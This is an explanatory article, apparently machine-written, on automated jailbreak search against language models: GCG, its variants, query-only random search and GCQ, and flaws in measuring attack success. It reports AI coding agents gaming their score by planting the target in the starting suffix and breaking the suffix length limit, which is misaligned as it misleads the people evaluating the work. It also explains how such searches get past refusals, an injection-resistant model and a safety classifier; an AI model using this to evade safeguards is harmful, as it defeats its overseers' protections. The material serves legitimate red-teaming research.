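# Adversarial prompt search with and without gradients: what loss values alone can and cannot achieve

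## What is adversarial prompt search, and what can the attacker see?

An adversarial prompt is text that an algorithm has chosen to make a language model behave in ways its makers did not intend. The best-known kind is the automated jailbreak, which gets an answer out of a model that would otherwise refuse. People also write jailbreaks by hand, using role play and false pretexts. A search algorithm instead tries a text, measures how close the model came to the behaviour the attacker wants, changes a word or two, and tries again. The same algorithms also have benign uses. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) collects 17 of them in one software toolkit and lists uses that include safety audits, tests of what a model has memorised, and recovery of the prompt behind a generated image.

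The algorithms differ most in the information they need. Some use the gradient of a loss, and computing it requires the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Others need only one number for each text they try, or even less.

### The loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the full list of V tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write an answer, the software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

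In the standard attack, the attacker leaves the request unchanged and adds a suffix, a short run of tokens that the search may change freely and that usually ends up as gibberish to a human reader. The attacker also fixes a target string, the text the model should produce. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard gradient-based search, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their target was only the opening of a compliant answer, since they expected the model to continue once it had begun to comply. The opening had to restate the request, because a search that aims only at a first word of agreement can succeed with a suffix that cancels the request and asks for something else.

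The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the target string. For a target of H tokens y₁, …, y_H after a prompt x,

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y_1,\dots,y_H \mid x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{H} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}).$$

Suppose the target is the harmless string "Turnips are lovely", which is three tokens long. After the prompt, the model gives "Turnips" a probability of 0.02. With "Turnips" in place it gives "are" 0.5, and with both in place it gives "lovely" 0.1. The whole string then has probability 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the loss is −ln 0.001 ≈ 6.91. The three tokens contribute 3.91, 0.69 and 2.30, so more than half of the loss comes from the first. A new suffix that raises the probability of "Turnips" from 0.02 to 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged lowers the loss to 4.61. The model would still almost never write the sentence, but the lower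 loss shows that the new suffix is an improvement. The method does not depend on the target being harmful, and *Talking Nonsense* (2024) reports GCG runs towards both benign and toxic texts.

Ben-Tov and Sharif write the general problem as

$$t^* = \underset{t \in \mathcal{T}}{\arg\min} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(p_i \oplus t \oplus s_i),\, y_i\big).$$

M is the model, and t is the string under search, which they call a trigger and which is the suffix in the standard attack. The text before t is pᵢ, typically the request, and the text after it is sᵢ, such as the formatting that chat software inserts before the model's answer. The target is yᵢ, and ⊕ means joining end to end. 𝒯 is the set of allowed strings, such as all strings of 20 ordinary tokens. The attacker wants a string for one request when N = 1, but for larger N sums the losses and looks for one string that works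 on many requests.

### The size of the search

With a vocabulary of 32,000 and a suffix of 20 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰ possible suffixes, or about 10⁹⁰. No algorithm can try them all, so the searches start from some string and improve it in small steps. The smallest step swaps one token. Each of the 20 positions can take 31,999 other tokens, so each suffix has 639,980 neighbours.

Zou and colleagues note that the natural method, testing every single-token swap and keeping the best, is not feasible. Their runs test 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 suffixes in all, which is 40% of the number in one complete round of swaps. Any practical search therefore needs a way to choose which few hundred swaps to test at each step, and the gradient can provide one.

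### Forward and backward passes

A forward pass is an ordinary run of the model. The model takes in tokens, each layer multiplies its input by its weights and passes the result to the next layer, and the model outputs probabilities. One forward pass over the prompt and target together gives every probability needed to compute the exact loss of one suffix.

A backward pass starts from the loss and works back through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much the loss would change if the values at each stage changed slightly. At the input, this gives the token gradient, which has V numbers for every position of the suffix, one for each token that could stand there. For 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, one backward pass gives 640,000 numbers. They only estimate the effect of swapping a token, because a gradient describes very small changes and a swap is a discrete jump, but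 they cover every neighbour at once.

The backward pass uses each layer's weights and the intermediate values from the forward pass. A customer who sends text to a model on a company's servers receives neither, so they cannot run a backward pass, however many forward passes they pay for.

### Levels of access

*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attackers who hold the weights, attackers who query a remote model, and attackers who prepare a prompt on another model and replay it on the target. Remote models return very different amounts of information to attackers who query them. *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) separates interfaces that return scores from those that return only text, and describes text-only interfaces as increasingly common. In the table below,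 a query is one prompt submitted to the target model.

| Access | What one query returns | What the attacker learns about the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (white-box) | Every value the model computes, and the token gradient if the attacker adds a backward pass | The exact loss, and an estimate for every possible swap |
| Full probabilities (loss-only) | The probability of every token in the vocabulary, at each position of the answer | The exact loss of the prompt tried |
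| A few top probabilities, or a score (loss-only) | The likeliest next tokens, for example five, or a single number from a classifier | The exact value for target tokens on the list; for others, only that they are less likely than the last one listed |
| Text only | One written answer | Nothing directly; the attacker must construct a substitute |
| Yes/no verdict (a stricter form of text-only) | One bit, such as "blocked" or "allowed" | Which side of a threshold the prompt fell on |
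| No queries | Nothing | Only the loss on a surrogate model, one the attacker runs locally |

The levels of access are less distinct than the table suggests. When Hayase and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5, OpenAI's interface no longer gave the probability of text supplied by the customer. It still listed the five most likely next tokens and let customers raise the probability of chosen tokens. The researchers combined these two features to reconstruct the loss one target token at a time. The attack still relied only on loss values, but each evaluation cost more, and the cost grew faster than the length of the target.

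An attack's requirements also depend on both its search algorithm and its loss. Ben-Tov and Sharif catalogue the two separately and combine their requirements. Random search, which changes some tokens and keeps the change if the loss improves, needs no gradient. With a loss on a full target string, it needs probabilities for the whole answer. With a loss on only the first token of the answer, it needs one probability. If the loss is another model's grade of the written answer, it needs only the answer's text.

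### Bandit feedback

The term "bandit feedback" comes from gambling. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a gambler facing several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look identical but pay differently. If the gambler plays the second of three machines and wins four coins, they learn something about that machine but not what the first or third would have paid. Bandit feedback gives the value of the option tried and no direct information about the others. An investor who buys one stock gets full feedback, because closing prices show how every other stock would have done. Slivkins uses "partial feedback" for the cases in between.

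An attacker with loss-only access is like the gambler, because each query gives the loss of one suffix but not the losses of its 639,980 neighbours. With the token gradient, the attacker gets the exact loss of one suffix and rough estimates for all its neighbours, which is richer but still partial feedback.

Most prompt searches use this feedback model but are not bandit algorithms in the strict sense. The gambler loses money on every bad pull, so a bandit algorithm has to balance trying new machines against playing the best one so far. It is usually judged by its regret, the gap between its total loss over all rounds and the total loss of the best single choice. In *Bandit Convex Optimisation*, Lattimore (2024) distinguishes this aim from finding one good point by the end, and gives attacks on a classifier whose weights are secret as a natural case for zeroth-order search, which uses function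 values but no gradients. If an attacker's 5,000th query succeeds, the first 4,999 matter little, apart from their price and the risk that the provider notices them.

Some work in this field does use bandit algorithms, but only to choose from a short list of options. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) applies them to a fixed list of known attacks, and *Red-Bandit* (2025) to a set of specialised variants of an attacking model. The list more or less has to be short because the regret bounds grow with the number of options. For EXP3, one of the algorithms in the first paper, regret over T rounds with n options is at most on the order of √(T n log n). With payoffs between 0 and 1, regret can never exceed T, so the bound is informative only when T is larger than n log n. Ignoring constants, that takes about two dozen rounds for ten attacks and about 8.6 million for the 640,000 or so single-token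 swaps of one suffix.

### Attack success rate

The search lowers a loss, but most experiments report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack meets some criterion for success. A lower loss usually goes with a higher success rate. When Ben-Tov and Sharif ran 14 search algorithms on four open models, the algorithms' rankings by lowest loss and by judged success had a correlation of 0.90. But the success rate is much less stable than the loss, because it depends on the judge and on how many tries count.

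An attack's success rate depends heavily on what counts as success. Zou and colleagues tested AutoPrompt, a gradient-based predecessor of GCG, on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. AutoPrompt succeeded in 25% of cases when the model had to produce an exact string, and in 95% when any reasonable attempt to comply counted.

Even when the aim is agreed, judges can disagree about how often an attack succeeds. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored eight attacks on three small open models with three judges: a check for the absence of stock refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a language model with a written grading scheme. GCG's success rate on Llama 2 was 34%, 4% and 18% respectively. Translating requests into languages with little training data scored 96.0% with the phrase check and 2.7% with the language-model judge. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 answers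 they inspected for this attack only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses nor helps. GCG scored 34% on Vicuna with the language-model judge, but the requests alone scored 24%. That is a gap of five requests out of 50, with no repeat runs, so it is weak evidence that GCG's suffixes had much effect on Vicuna.

A judge's errors can also create differences between models that are equally vulnerable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relation

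$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured rate}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. In their example two models both have α = 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If it recognises 90% of successes and passes 30% of failures on one model, the measured rate is 60%. If the figures on the other are 76% and 16%, it is 46%. They suspect that gibberish suffixes are especially prone to this, since a confused model may produce rambling answers that a judge takes for compliance.

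The number of attempts matters because the usual rate counts goals and not tries: a request counts as broken if any one of K answers passes. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

For p = 0.01 this rises to about 60% at K = 90 and 98% at K = 392. The value K = 392 comes from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, later re-examined by Chouldechova and colleagues. The study reported 89% success for a method that varied the model's sampling settings, against 31% for GCG, but the first method could pick the best of 392 answers per request while GCG had only one. These counts exclude queries made during the search, when GCG evaluated many thousands of suffixes before producing its single answer.

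Repeating a request can often succeed without any search. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 unaltered requests a hundred times at an ordinary sampling setting, and a language model judged at least one answer successful for half of the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 answers per request from the same model at a setting that makes its output far more random, and reached 83% on a different and partly milder set of requests. In an earlier study of those requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% with about as many attempts and a slightly different judge.

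## How does a gradient guide a search over words?

An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier can follow the gradient directly. Pixel brightness is a number, so the attacker can shift every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and still have an image. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because there are no intermediate values between words like "turnip" and "carrot". A token's number in the vocabulary is only a label, so tokens 4,000 and 4,001 may be unrelated.

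Inside the model, a prompt can be changed in small steps. The first layer replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of typically several thousand numbers, and the rest of the computation is a smooth function of those vectors. Gradient descent on the embeddings therefore works, and Zou and colleagues found such attacks relatively easy to build. But the optimised vectors usually match no token, and public interfaces accept text, not vectors. An attacker with the weights can either keep to real tokens and use the gradient to predict which swaps will help, or optimise the vectors freely and force them back onto tokens. GCG and most related methods take the first approach.

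### The first-order estimate

Hold every token fixed except the one at position i, and treat the loss as a function of the embedding at that position. Token a stands there now, with embedding e_a. For a candidate token b, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathcal{L}(e_b) \approx \mathcal{L}(e_a) + \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}\cdot(e_b - e_a).$$

The predicted change in loss is the gradient at that position times the difference between the two embeddings.

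Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the loss is 6.91, and the position holds "grey", with embedding (1, 0). The gradient there is (0.5, −1). For "garden", at (0, 1), the difference from "grey" is (−1, 1) and the predicted change is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, so the loss should fall to 5.41. For "stone", at (2, 0), the difference is (1, 0) and the loss should rise by 0.5.

The token gradient contains the same information in another form. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, write the choice of token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the chosen token and 0 for every other. The embedding is then the sum of all token embeddings weighted by this vector, and the chain rule gives the token gradient's entry for token v at position i:

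$$g_{i,v} = \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}\cdot e_v.$$

The predicted change from swapping a for b is g_{i,b} − g_{i,a}. Since g_{i,a} is the same for every candidate at position i, the most promising tokens are those with the most negative entries. In the example, the entries are 0.5 for "grey", −1 for "garden" and 1 for "stone".

Ranking the whole vocabulary this way takes little compute. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) estimates that it takes roughly one forward and one backward pass, because the extra multiplications are only as many as the model's output layer needs to score the vocabulary. However, the ranking can be inaccurate because the formula is a linear approximation around the current token's embedding, and the replacement's embedding may be far away.

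### From HotFlip to GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the estimate to attack text classifiers that read one character at a time. Earlier work had added noise to word embeddings without producing text. HotFlip instead estimates how every possible character change would affect the loss, then makes the changes with the largest predicted increase. The signs are reversed here because the attacker wants to raise the loss on the correct label. To combine several changes, it uses beam search, which carries forward the few most promising partial edits instead of just one. With a beam of width b and r changes, this takes on the order of br forward and br backward passes. Measuring every option exactly would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

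With at most 10% of the characters changed, the attack misled a news-topic classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when success required the classifier to be 90% confident in the wrong topic. The attack did much worse when it replaced whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to preserve the sentence's meaning, and could then build adversarial examples for only 41 film reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. The search for a jailbreak suffix has far more freedom because the suffix has no meaning to preserve.

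HotFlip uses the gradient estimate to choose the replacement token, but AutoPrompt uses it only to shortlist the k most promising tokens for a position. Shin and colleagues used AutoPrompt to look for trigger words that draw factual knowledge out of a language model. In the implementation described in *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021), the algorithm picks the position at random, measures the actual loss for each of the k candidates, and ignores any that bring no improvement.

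GCG also tests swaps at all positions together and keeps the best one, whereas AutoPrompt picks a position before it tests anything. Zou and colleagues call this change seemingly minor, but it had a large effect. On the exact-string test, GCG reached 88% on Vicuna-7B, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt, and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 3%. Some of that gap may come from the settings. Both methods used shortlists of 256 tokens and batches of 512, but a single position offers only 256 distinct swaps, so at least half of each AutoPrompt batch had to be repeats.

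### One iteration of GCG

With 20 suffix tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, as before, one iteration runs as follows.

1. One forward and one backward pass on the current suffix give the token gradient.
2. At each position the algorithm lists the 256 tokens with the most negative entries. That makes 5,120 shortlisted swaps, or 0.8% of all possible ones.
3. It draws 512 swaps at random, each time picking a position and then a token from that position's list.
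4. It runs a forward pass on each of the 512 resulting suffixes and records the exact loss.
5. The suffix with the lowest measured loss becomes the current one.

GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist tokens. It draws from each shortlist at random, with the 1st and the 256th token equally likely, and then selects among the resulting candidates by their measured loss. GCG can therefore tolerate a poor gradient estimate, because a bad prediction wastes one forward pass and the search goes wrong only if whole shortlists contain nothing useful. A bad batch can also set the search back for a while, because the published algorithm replaces the current suffix with the batch's lowest-loss candidate even if that candidate's loss is higher than the current one.

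A full run of 256,000 candidate evaluations needs only 500 backward passes, one per iteration. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) counts a backward pass as twice the arithmetic of a forward pass. By that count, the gradients and their forward passes take about 0.6% of the computation. An attacker who gives up the gradient therefore saves almost no computation and loses the information about where to look.

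A full run still takes a lot of computing time. Ben-Tov and Sharif timed 500 steps with 512 candidates on a 12-billion-parameter model, using one graphics processor. A popular implementation took about 149 minutes and their own took about 60, with nearly the same final loss. Both used the same algorithm, so the speed-up came entirely from engineering.

To find one suffix that works for many requests, GCG scales each request's token gradient to the same length, so that none dominates, and then adds the gradients together. It also adds up the losses. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with a single request and adding another each time the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. GCG can also sum both gradients and losses across several models if they divide text into the same tokens.

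### Letting the vectors move

Continuous relaxations let each position of the suffix hold a mixture of tokens, such as 60% "garden" and 40% "stone", and give the model the weighted average of their embeddings. The weights can change by tiny amounts, so ordinary gradient descent applies. At the end, each position has to be rounded to a single token, which can undo much of the reduction in loss. The model may respond to the mixture differently than to either word, so a low loss for the mixture doesn't guarantee a low loss after rounding.

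The methods differ mainly in their approach to limiting this damage. GBDA uses Gumbel-softmax to draw random, nearly pure mixtures from the current weights during the search, so the loss is mostly computed on inputs close to real tokens. PEZ keeps an unrounded vector at each position, but at every step it rounds that vector to a token, computes the gradient there, and applies the gradient to the unrounded vector. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves the result to the nearest mixture whose weights are non-negative and add up to one.

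Zou and colleagues ran GBDA and PEZ with 16 parallel attempts per target, but neither method got either model to output a target string exactly. On Vicuna, GBDA ended at a loss of 2.9 and PEZ at 2.3, compared with 0.1 for GCG. The same researchers found attacks easy when they didn't round the results back to tokens, so the rounding probably caused the failures.

Later relaxations did much better. Panfilov and colleagues tested 33 published methods, with equal computation, on making five small models produce ten random tokens. GBDA and PEZ ended at average losses of 11.0 and 11.2, while PGD reached 4.44 and another relaxation, ADC, reached 4.47, both close to GCG's 4.43. (These appear to be averages per target token, not sums over the whole target.) ADC narrows its mixtures as the search succeeds. Each position may keep about 2^w tokens, where w is a running average of how many target tokens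 the model still gets wrong. A position can therefore mix about 1,024 tokens when w is ten but only one when w reaches zero, at which point rounding no longer changes anything. ADC also rounds its mixtures at every step and saves the best suffix of actual tokens found so far, which it returns as the result.

### Variants of GCG

Most successors keep GCG's loop and change how it picks candidates. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, replace the current gradient with a running average,

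$$g \leftarrow \mu\, g + (1-\mu)\, g_t,$$

where g_t is the gradient at step t and μ sets how slowly old gradients fade. With μ = 0 the method, which they call MAC, is GCG again. The average damps the noise from step to step, so that a token reaches the shortlist by looking promising over several steps instead of only one.

For single requests on Vicuna, momentum raised success only slightly, from 75.0% for GCG to 76.6% at the best setting, with a spread of one or two points between repeat runs. For one suffix across 20 requests, average success rose from 38.1% to 48.6%, though the spread between the five runs was 15 points. Momentum plays a larger role with multiple requests because Zhang and Wei's version takes the gradient of one request at a time, so the running average combines information across requests. GCG's original multi-request version already does this by adding up the gradients.

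PAL, another variant from 2024, slightly changes how the algorithm samples its candidates, according to Ben-Tov and Sharif, and it outperformed GCG in their comparison. PAL can also take its gradient from a surrogate model and measure the losses on the target model. This works because GCG needs a gradient only to make the shortlist, and that gradient doesn't have to come from the target model.

GCG picks positions uniformly at random. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, examined 1,000 iterations and found that the winning swap usually replaced a token whose own entry in the token gradient was positive. Their method, MAGIC, considers only those positions and, if there are j of them, swaps about √j tokens at once. The first-order estimate partly supports this, since the predicted change in loss is g_{i,b}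 − g_{i,a}, which a large positive g_{i,a} makes more negative. But the estimate gives no reason to set the threshold at zero. MAGIC skips a position whose current token has an entry of −1 and whose best candidate has −5, yet considers one where the entries are 0.5 and 0, even though the predicted improvement is larger at the first position.

Li and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 1.5 times and a 74% success rate on Llama 2, compared with 54% for GCG. These results reflect both changes, so they do not show how much the sign rule contributes. On Panfilov and colleagues' random targets, MAGIC ended with a higher average loss than plain GCG (5.18 compared with 4.43).

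Xu and colleagues object to ranking candidates by the product of the gradient and the embedding difference. A candidate can score highly because it lies in the right direction or merely because it is far away, where a straight-line estimate is least reliable. TAO-Attack therefore first keeps the candidates whose direction best matches the downhill direction, measured by cosine similarity, and then favours those with a larger predicted drop in loss. The full attack also uses a new loss, but Panfilov and colleagues tested the selection rule without it. The rule alone reached 3.26 on the random targets, so it does seem to help by itself.

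### Optimisers designed by AI agents

Dozens of such variants have been published, and Panfilov and colleagues asked whether AI agents could design better ones. In their main set-up, Claude Opus 4.6 ran as a coding agent with access to code and results for the 33 published methods. It wrote only search algorithms and did not write adversarial suffixes itself. In each round, it read the results so far, wrote a new optimiser, ran it with a fixed amount of computation and checked the loss.

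The agent developed its algorithms on random-token targets because a method can't exploit the meaning of a random target. On new targets, the best published method with its original settings reached an average loss of 3.23 across five models. Tuning the published methods with Optuna, a standard tool for automatic tuning, lowered the best result to 2.51 with 100 trials per method, while the agent's best algorithms reached 1.85. The agent's algorithms did not lead on every model. On Llama-2-7B, its top two scored 4.17 and 4.49, slightly worse than untuned GCG at 4.15.

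The algorithms also worked on a task the agent had never seen. Meta-SecAlign-70B is a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the documents it processes. Panfilov and colleagues hid an instruction to print the word "Hacked", followed by an optimised suffix, in 50 documents. The agent's best algorithm succeeded every time, while the best tuned baseline succeeded 82% of the time.

Most of this came from recombining known parts. The decisive step on the random targets was the agent's sixth attempt, which combined ADC with a trick from an earlier GCG variant that scales down the gradient at certain layers of the model. Even before tuning, this combination beat everything Optuna had found. Some tuning then lowered its loss on the training targets to 0.54, against 1.41 for Optuna's best. A later merger and 46 variants that differed only in their settings lowered the loss to 0.12. The merger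 changed how the losses of parallel runs add up, which Panfilov and colleagues treat as equivalent to changing the step size, so the later gain came essentially from tuning. A separate agent based on another model, Kimi K2.6, independently found the same combination with different settings.

A second experiment, against a safety classifier from OpenAI with open weights, followed the same pattern. The best published method got 47.5% of 40 held-out harmful requests past the classifier, while the best algorithms from two independent runs got 75% and 80% past it. The 75% algorithm combines MAC's momentum with TAO-Attack's selection rule, and at first swaps two tokens at a time instead of one. The 80% algorithm builds on GCG. It also tries the best two swaps of a batch together, then the best three, and so on up to seven, and keeps the combination with the lowest measured loss. At regular intervals,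 it scrambles a few tokens of its best suffix and searches again from there.

The new ideas came mainly from these methods for escaping a dead end. The methods were new mostly to this field, since the scrambling scheme is iterated local search, which an optimisation handbook had described by 2003. Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamental novelty in the algorithms. They suspect that their set-up partly explains this, because the agent could only test complete attack runs and had little opportunity to explore half-formed ideas.

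The agents depended heavily on the human-made library. Claude reached a best training loss of 0.12 with the library and 2.12 when it started with GCG alone, although it had internet access and found one more published method there. GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 with the library and 6.03 without it.

Both agents also found ways to lower the score without improving the search. GPT-5.5 noticed that the suffix was longer than the target, so it put the target into the starting suffix. Late in one of the classifier runs, Claude lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, searched for lucky random starting points, and started each run from the previous run's best suffix. The training loss fell to 0.028, but the gain did not carry over to the held-out requests.

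## How can a search work from loss values alone?

GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates. It then chooses between them by their measured loss, and Hayase and colleagues built their attack on the observation that this choice requires only query access. An attacker without the weights can keep this step and only has to find another way to shortlist candidates. Hayase and colleagues also consider the gradient a rather weak signal, which is why GCG has to test so many of the candidates it suggests at every step.

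The simplest way to pick candidates is at random. Suppose the target is again "Turnips are lovely" and the current suffix, "grey table under seven", has a loss of 6.91. The algorithm draws five random swaps, submits the five new suffixes as queries and gets back five losses, which are invented here:

| Swap | New loss | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "table" → "garden" | 6.20 | −0.71 |
| "seven" → "window" | 7.35 | +0.44 |
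| "grey" → "root" | 5.80 | −1.11 |
| "under" → "behind" | 6.95 | +0.04 |
| "grey" → "loud" | 7.60 | +0.69 |

The new suffix is "root table under seven", and the target string is about three times as likely as before. If all five losses had been above 6.91, the algorithm would have kept the old suffix and drawn five more swaps. This procedure is called random local search.

The five losses aren't enough to predict the effect of using "root" and "garden" together. The two reductions in loss might add up, or the words might interfere with each other, and finding out takes another query.

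Random local search works as long as helpful swaps are not too rare. If 1% of all possible swaps lower the loss, a batch of five random swaps contains at least one helpful swap about 5% of the time, and a batch of 512 does about 99% of the time. If only 0.1% lower the loss, the batch of 512 contains one just 40% of the time. Helpful swaps tend to become rarer as the suffix improves, so the search slows down. Most of the designs below are meant to raise the share of good candidates among those tested, or to make more use of losses already computed.

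### Random search over blocks of tokens

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, adapted a random search method from 1963. They start with a suffix of 25 exclamation marks and repeat four steps:

1. Look up the current block size in a fixed schedule and choose a random place in the suffix.
2. Replace that many neighbouring tokens with random tokens from the whole vocabulary.
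3. Query the model and read off the probability that its answer begins with a chosen word of agreement.
4. Keep the change if this probability is higher than the best so far, and undo it otherwise.

A run lasts up to 10,000 iterations. The researchers allowed up to ten fresh starts, but one was usually enough.

The block size works like the step size in ordinary gradient descent. In the version Ben-Tov and Sharif tested, it starts at four tokens and shrinks as the search goes on. Early on, the suffix does nothing useful, so a large change loses little. Later, most of the tokens contribute something, and replacing four at once would usually make the suffix worse.

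GPT-4's interface listed only the 20 most likely tokens, but Andriushchenko and colleagues found it easy to write a prompt that got the chosen word onto that list. A bigger problem was that GPT-4 Turbo returned slightly different probabilities each time it received the same query. The algorithm compares each new value with the best one so far, so a single value that looks good only by chance can make it reject real improvements. The search still worked in most cases.

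The starting suffix mattered a great deal. Andriushchenko and colleagues first ran the search on requests where the chosen word was already fairly likely, then used the resulting suffixes as starting points for harder requests, a method they call self-transfer. On Llama-2-Chat-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge, random search succeeded on half of 50 requests from the usual start and on all 50 with self-transfer. Both results also depended on a long handwritten prompt around the suffix, although that prompt alone succeeded on none of the requests.

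The researchers tried to improve on uniform sampling from the whole vocabulary, for example by allowing only tokens in Latin characters, but this made the results worse. They did find a way to narrow the vocabulary on a related task, a 2024 competition to find secret triggers. The organisers had planted a different trigger in each of five models, and adding it to a request switched off that model's refusals. Entrants searched for the triggers using a scoring model that rated how safe each answer was. Plain random search was very inefficient with 32,001 possible tokens.

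All five models came from the same base model, so Andriushchenko and colleagues guessed that the trigger tokens' embeddings would differ unusually strongly between models. Comparing the embeddings cut the list of candidate tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. With 62 candidates, there are fewer than a billion possible five-token triggers, compared with about 3 × 10²² for the full vocabulary. Random search over these short lists won the competition. The comparison required the models' weights, but the search used no gradients.

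### Greedy Coordinate Query

Random local search keeps one suffix and discards every other one it has tested. Hayase and colleagues designed Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ) to keep a buffer of the best strings found so far. Each iteration runs as follows.

1. The algorithm takes the string with the lowest loss from those in the buffer that it has not yet explored.
2. It makes many copies of this string, each with one random token swapped at a random position.
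3. If the attacker has a surrogate model, it computes the loss of every copy on the surrogate and keeps only the most promising ones.
4. It queries the target model for the true loss of the copies that remain.
5. Any copy that beats the worst string in the buffer takes that string's place.

In the turnip example, a buffer with room for three strings would hold the new suffixes, with losses of 5.80 and 6.20, and the original suffix, with a loss of 6.91. The algorithm would explore the suffix with a loss of 5.80 next. If none of its neighbours were any good, the search could continue from the suffix with a loss of 6.20 without computing that loss again.

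The buffer also makes each query cheaper when the attacker has to reconstruct the loss one target token at a time, as Hayase and colleagues did on GPT-3.5. Each target token adds a positive amount to the loss, so a partial sum can only grow. Suppose the worst string in the buffer has a loss of 3.5 and a new candidate already reaches 3.91 at the word "Turnips". The candidate can't enter the buffer, so the attacker can skip the other two tokens. Stopping early cut the total cost of the attack by about 30%.

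The surrogate replaces the gradient in choosing which candidates to test. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, the algorithm scored 8,192 swaps per iteration on Mistral 7B, a small open model, and sent the best 32 to OpenAI. Mistral could give a rough idea of which swaps made a given string more likely. But this version had no safety training, so a prompt that worked on it would have revealed little about how to get past another model's refusals.

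The two models divide text into tokens differently, which complicates the search. Even on the target model, a swap can create a sequence of tokens that the tokenizer would never produce from the same text. If the search picks "abc" followed by "def", the interface may split the combined text into "abcd" and "ef". The researchers therefore converted every candidate to text and back to tokens before measuring its loss.

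### What the queries added

Hayase and colleagues ran these experiments on models from 2023 and 2024, so the success rates are a poor guide to current systems. The mechanism doesn't depend on the models' age, however. The test was stricter than an ordinary jailbreak test, because the model had to write one of 574 given strings word for word while picking its most likely token at every step.

On open models, the researchers used a variant closer to GCG. It took gradients from the surrogate and losses from the target, with 512 candidates in each of up to 500 iterations. With Vicuna 13B as the surrogate and Vicuna 7B as the target, the attack elicited 38.8% of the strings. Prompts optimised on the 13B model alone elicited none of them when replayed on the 7B model. Both attacks used the same surrogate, so the difference came from the target's loss values.

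The surrogate's gradients were still much less effective than the target's own, which raised success to 79.1%. The size of the gap depended on the pair of models. Vicuna 13B worked well as a surrogate for the 33B version, but the 7B version worked poorly for both larger models. Hayase and colleagues suggest that the two larger models are more similar to each other than to the smallest.

On GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the search could change all 20 tokens of the prompt, with a budget of $1 per string. It elicited 79.6% of the 574 strings for at most 10 cents each, and 86.0% for at most 20 cents each. The whole run cost $80.

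Part of this success came from the starting prompt. Hayase and colleagues filled the 20 tokens with copies of the target string, because language models tend to continue a repetition. For 28% of the strings, this prompt made the model write the target without any search, which accounts for about a third of the successes at 10 cents or less. When the researchers started from random tokens instead, the attack solved only 2 of the first 20 strings. At least on this budget, the search was therefore much better at improving a prompt that already made the target more likely than at building one from random tokens.

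The attack succeeded on 97.9% of target strings with 20 tokens or fewer, but its success rate fell sharply for longer ones. Hayase and colleagues offer two explanations. A long string doesn't fit into the starting prompt even once, and 20 tokens may not give the search enough freedom to control a longer text. They repeated the attack on 39 long strings that had failed, using 40-token prompts and a $2 limit, and all 39 succeeded at an average cost of 41 cents. This result doesn't show which explanation is right, because a longer prompt solves both problems.

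OpenAI's interface returned slightly different losses when the researchers repeated a query, but this did little harm. For a prompt they measured 1,000 times, the standard deviation was 0.068, while the best and worst strings in the buffer usually differed in loss by at least 3. About 90% of the prompts produced their target again on a second try.

Hayase and colleagues adapted AutoDAN, a jailbreak method that also works from loss values, to the same task on Vicuna 7B. One version produced 1 of the 574 strings and the other produced none, even though its suffixes were more than three times as long. AutoDAN was an effective jailbreak, so a search that can get some kind of compliant answer can't necessarily force an exact one.

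### Doing without a surrogate

Hayase and colleagues also tested a version that uses only queries to the target. Plain random swaps would have taken many queries, so they changed how the algorithm divides its queries between positions. The original GCG spreads 512 candidates over 20 positions, or about 26 for each. The new version first tries one swap at every position, then tests more tokens only at the position where the loss fell the most. AutoPrompt picks its position at random.

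The position trick works with or without gradients. When the researchers added it to GCG and kept the gradient, the attack needed about half as many queries to reach the same success rate on Vicuna 7B. When they drew the tokens completely at random, the attack still beat the original GCG by about 30%.

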